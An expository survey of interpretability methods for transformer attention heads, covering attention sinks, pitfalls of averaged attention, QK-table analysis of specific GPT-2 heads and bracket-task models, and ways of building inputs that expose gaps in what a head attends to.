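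Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax attention needs a sink to solve some tasks. In one such task, a model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a special trigger token and zero everywhere else. The attention weights must sum to one even where the output is zero. If much of that weight went to ordinary tokens, their value vectors would have to be almost zero, and the head could not output their average at the trigger. So nearly all the weight has to go to the start token, which carries no content. With several layers, the proof guarantees this in at least one layer at some position. Attention that cuts negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one can solve the task without a sink.

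The proof does not say how a real model directs so much attention to one place. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced this in GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 adds a fixed vector, the query bias, to every query, so each score includes a term that depends on the key position but not on the query:

```
extra score for position k = (query bias) · W_K x(k)
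```

This term is very large for the first position. The first layer's MLP turns that position's encoding, the vector that marks a token's place in the sequence, into a vector with huge values in a few coordinates. The query bias, after passing through W_K, is large in the same coordinates. Ran-Milo and colleagues altered each part in turn and measured the average attention to the first position in layers 4 to 11.

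| Change to the model | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query bias set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position's encoding replaced by the second's | 0.017 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| Three key-matrix columns at the large coordinates set to zero | 0.367 |
| Three random key-matrix columns set to zero | 0.563 |

In GPT-2 the sink is therefore at the first position, whatever the token, so an analyst can exclude it by position. This rule does not hold for every model. Many architectures form sinks without a query bias, and in Mistral-7B the first newline in a text is also a sink. It is safer to check each model separately for positions that receive a large share of attention across many unrelated inputs.

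Ran-Milo and colleagues counted only queries in the second half of each text. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second only to itself and the first, so early queries inflate the attention measured on the first position. The same precaution is useful when measuring any token type that tends to occur early.

Excluding too many tokens is also a risk. Oskin's list of sinks contains the start token, the first 64 positions, all newlines, and any position that receives more than 5% of the attention in a window of 2,048 tokens. This list would exclude every token in a 50-token prompt. Attention to newlines is also legitimate in some heads. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends from each newline to the previous one to help compute the width of a line.

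Excluding sink tokens can hide a blind spot even when the exclusion is correct. Suppose a query can attend to a start token and nine other positions, one of which holds the needed information. If the head puts 0.95 on the start token and 0.05 on the right position, that position's share without the sink is 1.0 and its ratio is 9. This looks like perfect attention, but the head has moved almost nothing from that position. The analyst should also report the unscaled weight on the target and how often the head is nearly switched off. Oskin counts a head as abstaining when at least 90% of its weight is on sinks. Half of Mistral-7B's heads abstain on fewer than 3.8% of queries, and a quarter abstain on more than 22.6%.

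### Weighting attention by the size of what moves

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed multiplying each attention weight by the size of the vector it scales, and re-examined the BERT results with that method. It found that separators contributed little despite their large weights, because their vectors were small. The more weight a separator got, the smaller its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). Ordinary tokens showed almost no such relation (−0.06).

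The correction therefore matters most at sinks. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) supports this, finding that value vectors within a head have nearly the same size at every position except the first. Once an analyst excludes the sinks, weighting by size should change most comparisons only a little.

Comparisons between common and rare words are an exception, at least in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues found that rarer words had larger vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.69 after they left out special tokens and punctuation. The correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.28, so raw weights would exaggerate how much information the head moves from common words such as "the".

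In Cunningham and Cirone's deletion tests, multiplying attention weights by vector size improved on raw attention, dividing by the size of the layer's output helped a little more, and adding direction worked best. They also define a version that sums to one over all the heads and positions in a layer, so that heads in the same layer can be compared. Raw weights don't allow this comparison because each head's weights sum to one however little the head writes.

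None of these measures can replace the raw weight in a search for blind spots. A position's contribution can be small because the head barely attends to it, or because the head attends to it but moves a tiny vector. Only the first case would be a gap in attention, so the analyst needs both the raw weight and the contribution.

### Averages that mislead

Averaging a head's attention over all inputs can hide opposite behaviours on different inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether sequences of brackets were valid. They defined a violation as a position by which more brackets have closed than opened, like the third bracket of "())(". Many of the models had a head that attended to violations when the last bracket was a violation, and to the other positions when it was not. If such a head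 gave violations 0.9 of its attention in half of the inputs and 0.1 in the other half, its average would be 0.5, and an analyst might conclude that it did not distinguish violations from other positions. Averaging separately over inputs that end in a violation and inputs that do not would show the pattern.

The choice of inputs can have the same effect. Ran-Milo describes a head in Llama 2-7B that other researchers found to be active on computer code but almost entirely inactive on Wikipedia text. If it were measured only on Wikipedia, it would seem to have no function. Some heads also have several unrelated functions, and averaging over all of a head's queries mixes those that serve different functions.

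Rare types give too few examples for a reliable average. In McDougall's sorting task, a thousand random lists would contain only about 45 gaps of 20 or more, and probably none of 30 or more, so the analyst has to build lists that contain large gaps. It also makes sense to estimate the error by resampling whole inputs, because queries from one text tend to behave alike and provide less information than the same number of independent queries.

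Testing many heads and token types also produces false gaps. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so testing 20 token types means 2,880 comparisons, and a 5% threshold would flag about 144 of them by chance. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) shows one way to guard against this. Xu divided 2,000 texts into four groups according to how a model processed them, looked for clusters of related heads in each group, and kept the best score, 0.191. Xu then divided the same texts at random ten times to see what chance would produce. The best scores from these random divisions averaged 0.085, with a maximum of 0.151. For token types, the equivalent check is to shuffle the labels among the positions of each input and record the lowest ratio across all heads and token types.

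### The induction score

The most widely used type average today measures induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token after it. The researcher feeds the model N tokens followed by the same N tokens again. Position t in the second copy should attend to position t − N + 1 in the first, and the score is the average weight on that position:

```
induction score = 1/(N − 1) × Σ_{t = N+1}^{2N−1} weight(t, t − N + 1)
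```

This is total(T) for a type with exactly one member per query, with sinks left in. Random tokens make the measurement clean because only the earlier copy helps predict the next token.

Studies choose N differently, which changes what a given score means. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses 50 random tokens and averages over 40 sequences, while *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 common tokens. The average even share is about 0.014 with 50 tokens and 0.0007 with 1,000, so a score of 0.1 is about 7 times the even share in the first study and about 144 times in the second. Comparisons of scores across papers should include these ratios.

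The attention score doesn't measure what the head writes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) adds a copying score, which measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Only 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed both tests. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads to the training examples that produced them, and found that a score based on attention alone identified those examples less well than one that included the head's output.

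Luger and colleagues instead calculate the score on passages of ordinary text where a token recurs. This shows what the head does on realistic inputs, but it still counts only exact repeats. They found induction heads in the middle layers that match more loosely. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the two words rhyme. The induction score didn't count this match because "gleam" had not appeared earlier. A low score for exact repeats is therefore weak evidence that a head ignores earlier context in general.

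On ordinary text, heads also divide their attention among many types. Oskin sorted each head's attention in Mistral-7B into twelve types, such as the previous token, the start of a sentence, and the token after an earlier copy. The largest type held only 23% of the median head's non-sink attention. For such a head, an analyst can rarely be confident which type it should attend to, and a low ratio for one type means little.

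### The bracket objection

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, raise the more basic objection that a model can solve a task perfectly while its attention pattern shows no sign of how. They studied models that predict the next bracket in nested sequences with several bracket types, such as "[()]". To predict a closing bracket correctly, the model must know the type of the last bracket still open. The obvious solution is a head that attends to that bracket.

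Wen and colleagues proved that this solution is one of many. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth (the number of brackets open at that point). A matched pair such as "()" doesn't affect what may come next, so its two brackets can cancel in the second layer's average. This leaves only the contributions of the brackets that are still open, each marked with its depth, and the MLP can compute the type of the deepest one. For the cancellation to work at any length, the difference between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same for every closing-bracket query. Very different attention patterns satisfy this condition, including uniform attention. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the model, it reached more than 99% accuracy.

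Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. The researchers trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points, and all of them predicted the closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time. They measured how much the second-layer patterns differed between models by summing the squared differences between the attention weights. The average difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. It fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer's output in one particular form, so the variety depends partly on how much freedom the first layer has.

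This is a serious problem for the first step of the procedure. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the head finds the last open bracket would correctly measure an even spread of attention, get a ratio of 1 where a working lookup head would have 50 or more, and report a blind spot in a model that makes almost no mistakes. Wen and colleagues claim only that interpretable patterns may be uncommon, not that they never arise.

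Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found the interpretable pattern in almost every model they trained. Their models also had two layers with one head each, but handled 20 or more bracket types and deeper nesting. The second-layer head gave the last open bracket at least 98% of its attention, while an even split across positions would give it about 1.3%. Blocking attention to that position reduced accuracy on distant pairs of brackets by 0.967, while blocking a random position reduced it by 0.014. Wen and colleagues used only two bracket types and nested them at most four deep. It may be harder for matched pairs to cancel when there are more types and levels, but neither group tested this.

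One of Sharma and colleagues' models learned the same lookup in its first layer instead, with similar accuracy. Anyone who assumed that its second-layer head did the lookup, as in the other models, would have found a blind spot in that head.

They also show that information can be present in a model without the final answer depending on it. A simple predictor trained on the residual stream could estimate a bracket's depth with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the directions it used had little or no effect on accuracy. Those directions may still matter earlier in the computation, because removing them from the queries and keys cut attention to the last open bracket by 0.78 or more. So being able to read the needed information from a key position does not prove that the head's function is to fetch it.

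### What an average can establish

During training, a head's attention pattern can also be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Xu set the outputs of groups of heads to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing random groups of the same size. In two language models, heads that attend to the first token already mattered to the output about two billion training tokens before their attention pattern appeared. At another point in training, removing heads that attended sharply to the previous token did no more damage than removing random heads. Zeroing the cluster that scored 0.191, well above chance, improved the model's predictions.

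Researchers have largely stopped treating attention averages as explanations, as some did in the BERT era. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats them as a source of hypotheses that need causal tests such as ablation. Luger and colleagues trace an attention score back to the query and key features that produced it, which gives a reason for the attention, unlike a label such as "noun".

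Li and colleagues show that averages still have predictive value. They trained 270 models on bracket sequences that fit two rules, one that checked nesting and one that only counted brackets. Models with a head that tracked violations on this data usually applied the nesting rule to new sequences where the two rules disagreed. Ablation showed that some of those heads worked against the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted it. A low average ratio for some token type can therefore help an analyst choose which inputs to try next, even when it is misleading about what the head contributes to the answer.

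## Finding the cause in the head's weights

An analyst can often learn why a head gives a token type little attention on average by examining the head's weights. With these, the analyst can calculate the head's score for any pair of tokens without running the model on text. This works best in the first layer, where the residual stream at each position holds only a token vector and, in models like GPT-2, a position vector.

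### The table of scores

Write E(a) for the vector of token a, P(q) for the vector of position q, and M for the product of W_Q and W_K, divided by √d. The score from token a at position q to token b at position k is then a sum of four terms:

```
score = E(a)·M E(b) + E(a)·M P(k) + P(q)·M E(b) + P(q)·M P(k)
```

| Term | Depends on |
|---|---|
| E(a)·M E(b) | the two tokens |
| E(a)·M P(k) | the query token and the key's position |
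| P(q)·M E(b) | the query's position and the key token |
| P(q)·M P(k) | the two positions |

Computing the token term for every pair of tokens gives the head's QK table, which has one row per query token and one column per key token. The sum leaves out layer normalisation and any bias vectors. In GPT-2 Small the table has about 2.5 billion entries, so in practice analysts compute only the rows and columns for the token types in question.

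As with any attention scores, only entries in the same row can be compared. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that keys do not compete within a column. A token type that a head systematically ignores must therefore score lower than other keys in many separate rows. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) subtracts each row's average before plotting, which makes the rows easier to read side by side.

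Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, read such a table in models simple enough to leave little doubt about its interpretation. They trained 151 one-layer, one-head transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The rows of the table were nearly identical, so the query token hardly mattered. Along each row, the score rose by an average of 1.236 for each step up in the key number, which gives a number about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. Entries in the position part averaged only 0.31, and setting that part to zero left accuracy at 99.9%, so these heads attend by size and ignore order.

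In other heads, the position part of the score determines which tokens get little weight. GPT-2 Small has several first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. In L0H1 (layer 0, head 1, both counted from zero), the position part falls off with distance, so a distant copy gets much less weight than a near one even though the token part of the score is the same for both. L0H5 doesn't have this bias because its position part is nearly flat.

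### Low score or stronger rival

A position's weight depends on its own score and on the combined score of the positions it competes with:

```
rivals(k)    = log Σ_{j ≠ k} exp(score(q, j))
weight(q, k) = 1 / (1 + exp(rivals(k) − score(q, k)))
```

In the earlier softmax example, adding position D raised the combined score of the positions other than A from 2.13 to 5.05, while A's score stayed at 4. The same thing can happen in the models that Gross and colleagues trained. At the average slope, 31 gets about 77% of the weight in the list 31, 30, 12, 5, but about 53% in the list 31, 30, 30, 30.

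An analyst can compute the target position's score and its strongest rival's score on inputs where the head gives the target enough weight and on inputs where it doesn't, and see which one changed. Both scores should be measured relative to the same reference, such as the row's average over a fixed set of tokens, because a constant added to the whole row would otherwise look like a change. Editing the input provides a second check. If replacing the strongest rival with an ordinary token restores the target's weight, the rival was the cause. If most of the freed weight goes to the start token instead, the target's score was already too low.

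### A previous-token head that cannot look back to the first position

In *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell separated the token and position parts by running a two-layer, attention-only model twice, once with only its position vectors and once with only its token vectors. One of the model's first-layer heads, L0H3, attends to the previous token, and an induction head in the second layer depends on it.

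On random tokens, with the query at position 8, the head puts nearly all of its attention weight on position 7 when it uses only the position vectors. When it uses only the token vectors, it puts all of the weight on the start token at position 0, because the start token has a high score and the random tokens' scores average out to the same value at the other positions. With both, the weight goes mainly to positions 0 and 7, and positions 6 and 8 get about 0.07 each.

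The position part fails only at position 1, where it does not direct attention back to position 0. This gap is invisible in ordinary use because position 0 holds the start token, whose high token score brings the attention back.

Farrell then tested induction at the start of the text. The model read a pair of tokens, A then B, and later read A again. It should then have predicted B. With the start token at position 0 and the pair at positions 1 and 2, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055. With no start token and the pair at positions 0 and 1, it gave B 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 7,000 times less.

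This result is weaker evidence about the position gap than it looks, because the second sequence removes the start token as well as moving A to position 0. Farrell says the failure could instead come from what L0H3 writes or from the induction head's own queries and keys. His best guess is that the model always had a start token in training and can't be expected to work without one.

If he is right, position 0 never held anything L0H3 needed during training, so ignoring it did no harm. In the test sequence the position did matter, and nothing made up for L0H3 ignoring it. Another head in the same layer attends mostly two tokens back, but judging by its position vectors alone, it also gives about 0.28 of its weight to the previous token. Whatever it contributed at position 1 did not correct the prediction.

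### L1H5: related words, but not the word itself

GPT-2 Small's head L1H5 attends from a word to other words of the same kind. "Cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", "red" to "blue" and "green", and "Monday" to "Tuesday". But "red" does not attend to an earlier "red", or to variants such as "RED". When the text has no related word, the head attends to the first position, even if the current word appeared earlier. So the earlier copy gets little weight because its own attention score is low, not because related words outscore it.

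L1H5 is in the second layer, so its input could contain anything the first layer added. Mean-ablating the position vectors or the first attention layer's output had almost no effect on the attention pattern, but the token vectors and the first MLP were essential. The QK table is therefore still accurate if it replaces each token's vector with the sum of its embedding and the first MLP's output for that token. In that table, scores are high between related words and low on the diagonal, where the query and key are the same word.

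A low diagonal is odd because similar vectors usually have large dot products, and a vector is most similar to itself. The cause is in the matrix M, which is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. When query and key swap places, the symmetric part's score stays the same and the antisymmetric part's score changes sign. The antisymmetric part always gives an identical pair a score of zero, so the low diagonal comes from the symmetric part, which reproduces the whole pattern on its own.

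A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions along which it only scales a vector, by a factor called the eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue also flips the vector. Each direction contributes to the score the product of its eigenvalue, the query's component in that direction and the key's component, and the score is the sum of these contributions. When the eigenvalue is negative, the direction lowers the score if the two components have the same sign and raises it if they have opposite signs.

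Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Let the first direction separate animals from days of the week, with eigenvalue 2, and let the second distinguish words within a group, with eigenvalue −4. Set "cat" to (1, 0.5), "dog" to (1, −0.5) and "Monday" to (−1, 0.5). The score from x to y is then 2·x₁·y₁ − 4·x₂·y₂, and the row for "cat" is:

| Key | Score | Weight | Score with −4 set to 0 | Weight |
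|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.50 |
| dog | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Monday | −2 − 1 = −3 | 0.002 | −2 | 0.01 |

The positive eigenvalue keeps attention within the group, and the negative one shifts it from the word itself to the other words in the group. With a single negative direction, this works cleanly for only two animals. A real head has many negative directions, so many words in a group can differ from one another.

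Any head that behaves this way must have a negative eigenvalue. Suppose "cat" scores "dog" above "cat", and "dog" scores "cat" above "dog". Let d be the difference between the two words' vectors. Then

```
d·M d = score(cat, cat) + score(dog, dog) − score(cat, dog) − score(dog, cat) < 0
```

A matrix whose symmetric part has no negative eigenvalues cannot produce a negative value here. This holds even if the head has a bias towards certain key tokens, because the bias cancels in the sum.

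The direct evidence for L1H5 is less decisive than this arithmetic. Of the 64 eigenvalues examined, 33 are negative, but a random symmetric matrix would also have about half its eigenvalues below zero. Self-avoidance depends on how strongly the words' vectors point along the negative directions. Scaling up the negative eigenvalues strengthened the self-avoidance, and setting them to zero or reversing their sign made words attend to themselves. Part of that result is guaranteed, since each negative eigenvalue can only lower a word's score with itself. It is more informative that attention between related words survived. The test changed only the computed table, not the running model.

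Whether the head needed the ignored word depends on the head's job. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) found L1H5 in the circuits (sets of components) that GPT-2 Small uses to continue sequences such as "1 2 3". Removing it from the circuit reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27.8% on numerals and 18.7% on number words. They describe it as a similar-member detector, in which numbers attend to numbers and months to months, regardless of order. In a rising sequence, an earlier copy of the current number adds nothing, so ignoring it is not a blind spot for a head with this job.

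Other heads do attend to earlier copies of a token. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identified L0H5 and L3H0 in GPT-2 Small as duplicate-token heads. It used an auxiliary network to break the output of the model's attention layers into separate features. Neither head is parallel to L1H5, because they are in different layers from it. By the same analysis, more than 90% of the model's heads perform at least two tasks. L1H5 may have another task in which an earlier copy matters, which would change the verdict.

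### L4H11 and repeated tokens

L4H11 is GPT-2 Small's cleanest previous-token head. It attends almost exclusively to the token before the current one, but it does this less well when the two tokens are identical, as in "had had".

The obvious way to find the previous token is to match position vectors: position 8 attends to whatever carries the vector for position 7. L4H11 does not depend on this. Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions become indistinguishable, left its attention pattern nearly unchanged. The precise information about order comes from earlier layers, in steps:

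1. Some early heads attend roughly evenly to all earlier tokens. Because a token can only attend backwards, what they write differs from position to position, and this gives the stream a second signal of position.
2. Heads such as L2H2 and L3H3 have scores that rise with position. The mask removes later tokens, which would otherwise score highest. The current token would then win, but these heads also lower the score of any token that matches the current one. The previous token is left with the highest score, and gets about two thirds of the weight.
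3. L4H11 combines what several such heads have written and attends to the previous token much more sharply.

Identical neighbours cause a problem in step 2. In an invented example, the scores for positions 1 to 5 are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a match with the current token at position 5 subtracts 4.

| Position | Score | Weight | Score if 4 and 5 match | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.08 |
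| 2 | 2 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.23 | 3 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.08 |

The previous token's score drops sharply, and most of the attention moves one position too far back. L4H11 then receives a wrong or weak signal, so the cause of its gap is upstream and cannot be found in its own weights.

Two interventions support the account. Preventing every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupted L4H11's pattern, even with the position vectors intact. Averaging the accumulated position signal in groups of ten positions just before L2H2 badly damaged that head, but doing the same just before layer 4 had little effect on L4H11. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) used a different method and found that where L4H11 attended from "went" back to "John", the weight components that mattered included one that responds to names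 on the key side and two that respond to following a name on the query side. Ablating the set of components that mattered suppressed the pattern. One would expect this if earlier heads had already marked "went" as coming after a name.

The evidence for the failure is weak, just a visible flaw in one attention pattern at a pair of repeated tokens. The head certainly needed to attend to that position, because its sole function is to fetch information from the previous token, and induction heads depend on that information. In one test, redirecting L4H11's attention and doubling its output changed the model's most likely continuation of a repeated list from "turtle" (99%) to "pirate" (65%). Redirecting the attention without doubling the output had little effect, probably because the earlier heads supply much of the same information.

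Those heads make poor backups for repeated tokens, though. The six strongest, in layers 1 to 3, all lower the score of a matching token, so they should fail on the same inputs. The current position already holds the same word as the missed position, and a duplicate-token head could mark it as a repeat. Nobody has measured whether later layers use this information.

Runs of one token can also cause problems in other models, for a different reason. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the first attention layer of LLaMA-2 gives the same output for a single token as for a long run of copies. LLaMA-2 does not add position vectors to the residual stream, so identical tokens have identical value vectors in the first layer, and their average is the same however the head distributes its weight.

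### B5H0: brackets that attention does not follow

In L1H5 and L4H11, the odd behaviour is in the attention scores. A head's OV circuit can also suggest an ability that its QK circuit never uses. In 2026, Panchal trained a character-level transformer with six layers of four heads on the works of Nietzsche and studied B5H0, a head in the last layer.

B5H0 had the highest copying score, 0.615, and the next head scored 0.35. The copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues of a head's OV table (the real parts, where they are complex) divided by the sum of their magnitudes. It is close to 1 when attending to a token mostly raises that token's own logit. B5H0's OV table also had a pattern that looked like grammar. Attending to "(" raised the logit of ")" by 0.556, while attending to ")" lowered the logits of both brackets.

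To close brackets correctly, the head would also have to attend to the one that is still open. Panchal checked this on a few hand-written sentences. In "A (B (C) D", the first bracket is still open and the second is closed, but the head attended more to the second. Across the test sentences, it attended to the most recent opening bracket, whether or not that bracket still needed closing. Otherwise B5H0 behaved as an induction head.

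Attending to the latest bracket is enough unless brackets are nested. If the latest bracket is "(", the OV table favours ")", and if it is ")", the table discourages another ")". But when an inner pair has closed and the outer one is still open, the head ignores the outer "(", which is the position that matters for predicting ")".

This is better described as an ability that the QK circuit never uses than as a blind spot. The only evidence that the head's job is to close brackets is its OV table, and its attention suggests that its job is induction. Panchal did not test whether any of the model's other 23 heads close nested brackets, and says that the checks were observational and that stronger tests could prove them wrong. The OV table is also open to doubt, because it describes what a last-layer head would write if each position held only its own character, but five earlier layers have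 already added to the residual stream.

### Heads in later layers

The same problem affects the QK tables of late heads. In GPT-2 Small, even the position signal changes with depth. At layer 2 it lies in nearly the same three dimensions as the original position vectors, to within about 10 degrees, but traces a different curve through them. Testing L2H2 with the original vectors would therefore give the wrong scores.

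One workaround is to choose idealised inputs that resemble what the head normally receives. *Copy Suppression* (2023) did this for L10H7, the head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logits of words already in the text. For the query it used the vector that represents a confident prediction of a token, and for the key the first MLP's output for a token. In the resulting table, a predicted token's own column ranked near the top of its row. It ranked much lower when ordinary token vectors were used for both the query and the key, so the head matches predictions to words, not just words to words. According to the paper, this setup does not fully reproduce how the head works on real text.

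Another option is to keep the real inputs and split each one into parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks the weights into components and writes a head's score on a given text as a sum over pairs of components, which can show what lowered the score at an ignored position. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* does something similar with features. Over 100 John-and-Mary prompts, eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in the score that a late head gives to the second name. Terms involving the part of the residual stream that the features failed to capture explained about another 15%. The same pairs raised the score when the names came in one order and lowered it in the other, so averaging over both orders would have hidden most of the effect.

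Not every head can be explained by as few as eight pairs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports that a score can depend on a very large number of feature pairs, and that a rule built from one feature at each position misses cases where positive and negative interactions nearly balance. In those cases, a small change elsewhere in the text can make the head ignore a position it would otherwise attend to, and no single feature pair will be the cause.

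## Building inputs that expose the gap

An analyst who can explain why a head ignores certain positions can also predict inputs on which the head will supply the wrong information. The analyst can derive such inputs from the head's scores, collect cases that were rare in training, or search for inputs on which two heads push the answer in opposite directions.

An input is adversarial-looking if a head's attention pattern would lead an analyst to predict a wrong answer, whether or not the model gives one. If the model does answer wrongly, as McDougall's sorting model does on lists with large jumps, nothing made up for the head's mistake. If the model is right, something else supplied the missing information, and the analyst can use that input to look for it. An ordinary search for errors would discard the inputs that the model gets right.

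Inputs of this second sort are harder to find when a model has only one head per layer, as Sharma and colleagues' bracket models did. The researchers also trained this architecture on sentences in which a final verb must agree with a subject several words back. The models were more than 99% accurate. Hiding the subject from the head at the verb's position reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

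### Deriving inputs from the head's scores

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used a mechanism they had found in a model's weights to build inputs that made the model fail. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves few enough connections to trace by hand. One task was to decide whether a list should end with one closing square bracket or two.

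The circuit has two heads. The first head's queries are close to zero and its keys are the same at every position, so it spreads its attention evenly over the text. It averages a signal that is active only at opening brackets, and the model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. The second head, two layers later, turns the average into a yes-or-no decision. It attends to a sink when the average is low, but when the average is high it attends elsewhere and raises the score of the double bracket.

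An average is a poor substitute for a count. As an invented example, suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the second head's threshold is 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets, correct |
| Flat list after a stray opening bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets, wrong |
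| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | one bracket, wrong |

Both predicted failures occurred. An unmatched bracket in a code comment before a flat list made the model close the list with two brackets, and long nested lists made it predict only one. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, so that failure does not come from the sparse training.

The long list is closer to a blind spot, because each opening bracket gets less weight as the text grows, and here the model fails along with the head. Larger language models also make bracket errors, and *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes these to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones.

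### Collecting cases that were rare in training

Finding rare cases requires less knowledge of the head. The analyst lists the features that determine the right answer and looks for combinations that seldom or never appeared in the training data.

Li and colleagues used one such combination in their bracket experiment. The counting rule and the nesting rule both gave the right label for all of their million training strings, so they tested the 270 models on 1,000 strings with equal counts but improper nesting, such as `))((()`.

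All the models had been at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they gave very different answers on the new ones. One cluster accepted nearly all of them, as a counting rule would. Another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires. A small third cluster judged each string by its first bracket. Those models could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-bracket rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on the kinds of strings they had seen.

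Attention patterns can also change on unfamiliar inputs. On the new strings, a quarter of the heads whose preference for violations depended on the last bracket showed the opposite of the preference their earlier behaviour predicted. An analyst therefore has to measure attention again on the constructed inputs.

The same is true of ablation. Forcing every head to attend evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it changed accuracy on the new strings substantially. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suspect that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. If so, an ablation on ordinary inputs can make a head look dispensable even though the model relies on it in rare cases.

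Training strings that nearly break one condition may be especially informative. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the same bracket task and estimated how much extra weight on each training string would change the local learning coefficient of the counting solution and of the nesting solution. This coefficient is the measure of a solution's complexity that Urdshals and Urdshals applied to sorting. The strings with the largest difference between the two estimates could be interpreted as "almost nested" or "almost equal". Retraining with different weights on these strings changed the proportion of models that learned each rule. The method ranks training examples for a whole model, so it would suggest inputs to try but not which head would fail on them.

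### A bracket checker with two tests

Redwood Research studied a transformer in which parallel heads handle separate tests of the same string. The model has three layers with two heads each, and it classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It has no attention mask, so each position can attend to both earlier and later ones. Position 0 holds a start token, and the brackets begin at position 1. The model's classification is read from position 0, and it is 99.99% accurate on random strings.

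The researchers concluded that the model works from right to left. For each position i, let p(i) be the share of opening brackets among the brackets from i to the end of the string. A balanced string passes two tests:

```
count test:    p(1) = 0.5
horizon test:  p(i) ≤ 0.5 for every position i
```

The count test checks that the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The horizon test checks that every opening bracket has a later partner. The string `()))` passes the horizon test but fails the count test, because only one of its four brackets is an opening one. The string `())(` has equal counts but fails the horizon test at the last position, where p is 1.

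Four of the six heads do most of the work:

1. At each position, head 0.0 (layer 0, head 0) attends roughly evenly to that position and everything after it. It writes nearly opposite vectors for opening and closing brackets, so its output is close to (2p − 1) times a fixed vector. The output is zero when p is 0.5 and changes sign there.
2. The MLPs in layers 0 and 1 turn this into yes-or-no results. They compute the count test at position 1 and the horizon test at every position.
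3. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count result from position 1 to position 0.
4. Head 2.1 attends to positions where the horizon test failed and carries the news to position 0.

Heads 2.0 and 2.1 are in the same layer, so neither can respond to the other's output.

### Strings on which the two heads disagree

For each string, the researchers estimated how far each of these two heads pushed the prediction towards "balanced" or "unbalanced" by combining the head's output with the rest of the residual stream from randomly chosen strings. They then plotted each string by its two estimates and coloured it by the tests it failed.

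| String | Expected push | What the plot showed |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both tests | both heads towards "balanced" | as expected |
| Fails only the count test | 2.0 towards "unbalanced", 2.1 towards "balanced" | as expected |
| Fails only the horizon test | 2.0 towards "balanced", 2.1 towards "unbalanced" | 2.0 also pushed towards "unbalanced" on about half |
| Fails both tests | both heads towards "unbalanced" | 2.1 sometimes pushed towards "balanced" |

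Heads can disagree even when there is no gap. On strings that fail only the count test, they disagree because they have different jobs, and head 2.1 is correct not to reject them. The analyst has to keep only the strings that head 2.1 should reject given its stated job, here the last two rows.

The third row shows that the researchers had described head 2.0 too narrowly, because the head also checks whether the first bracket is an opening one. By symmetry, half of all strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets start with a closing one, which matches the half that head 2.0 rejected. These strings always fail the horizon test, so head 2.0 duplicates part of head 2.1's work.

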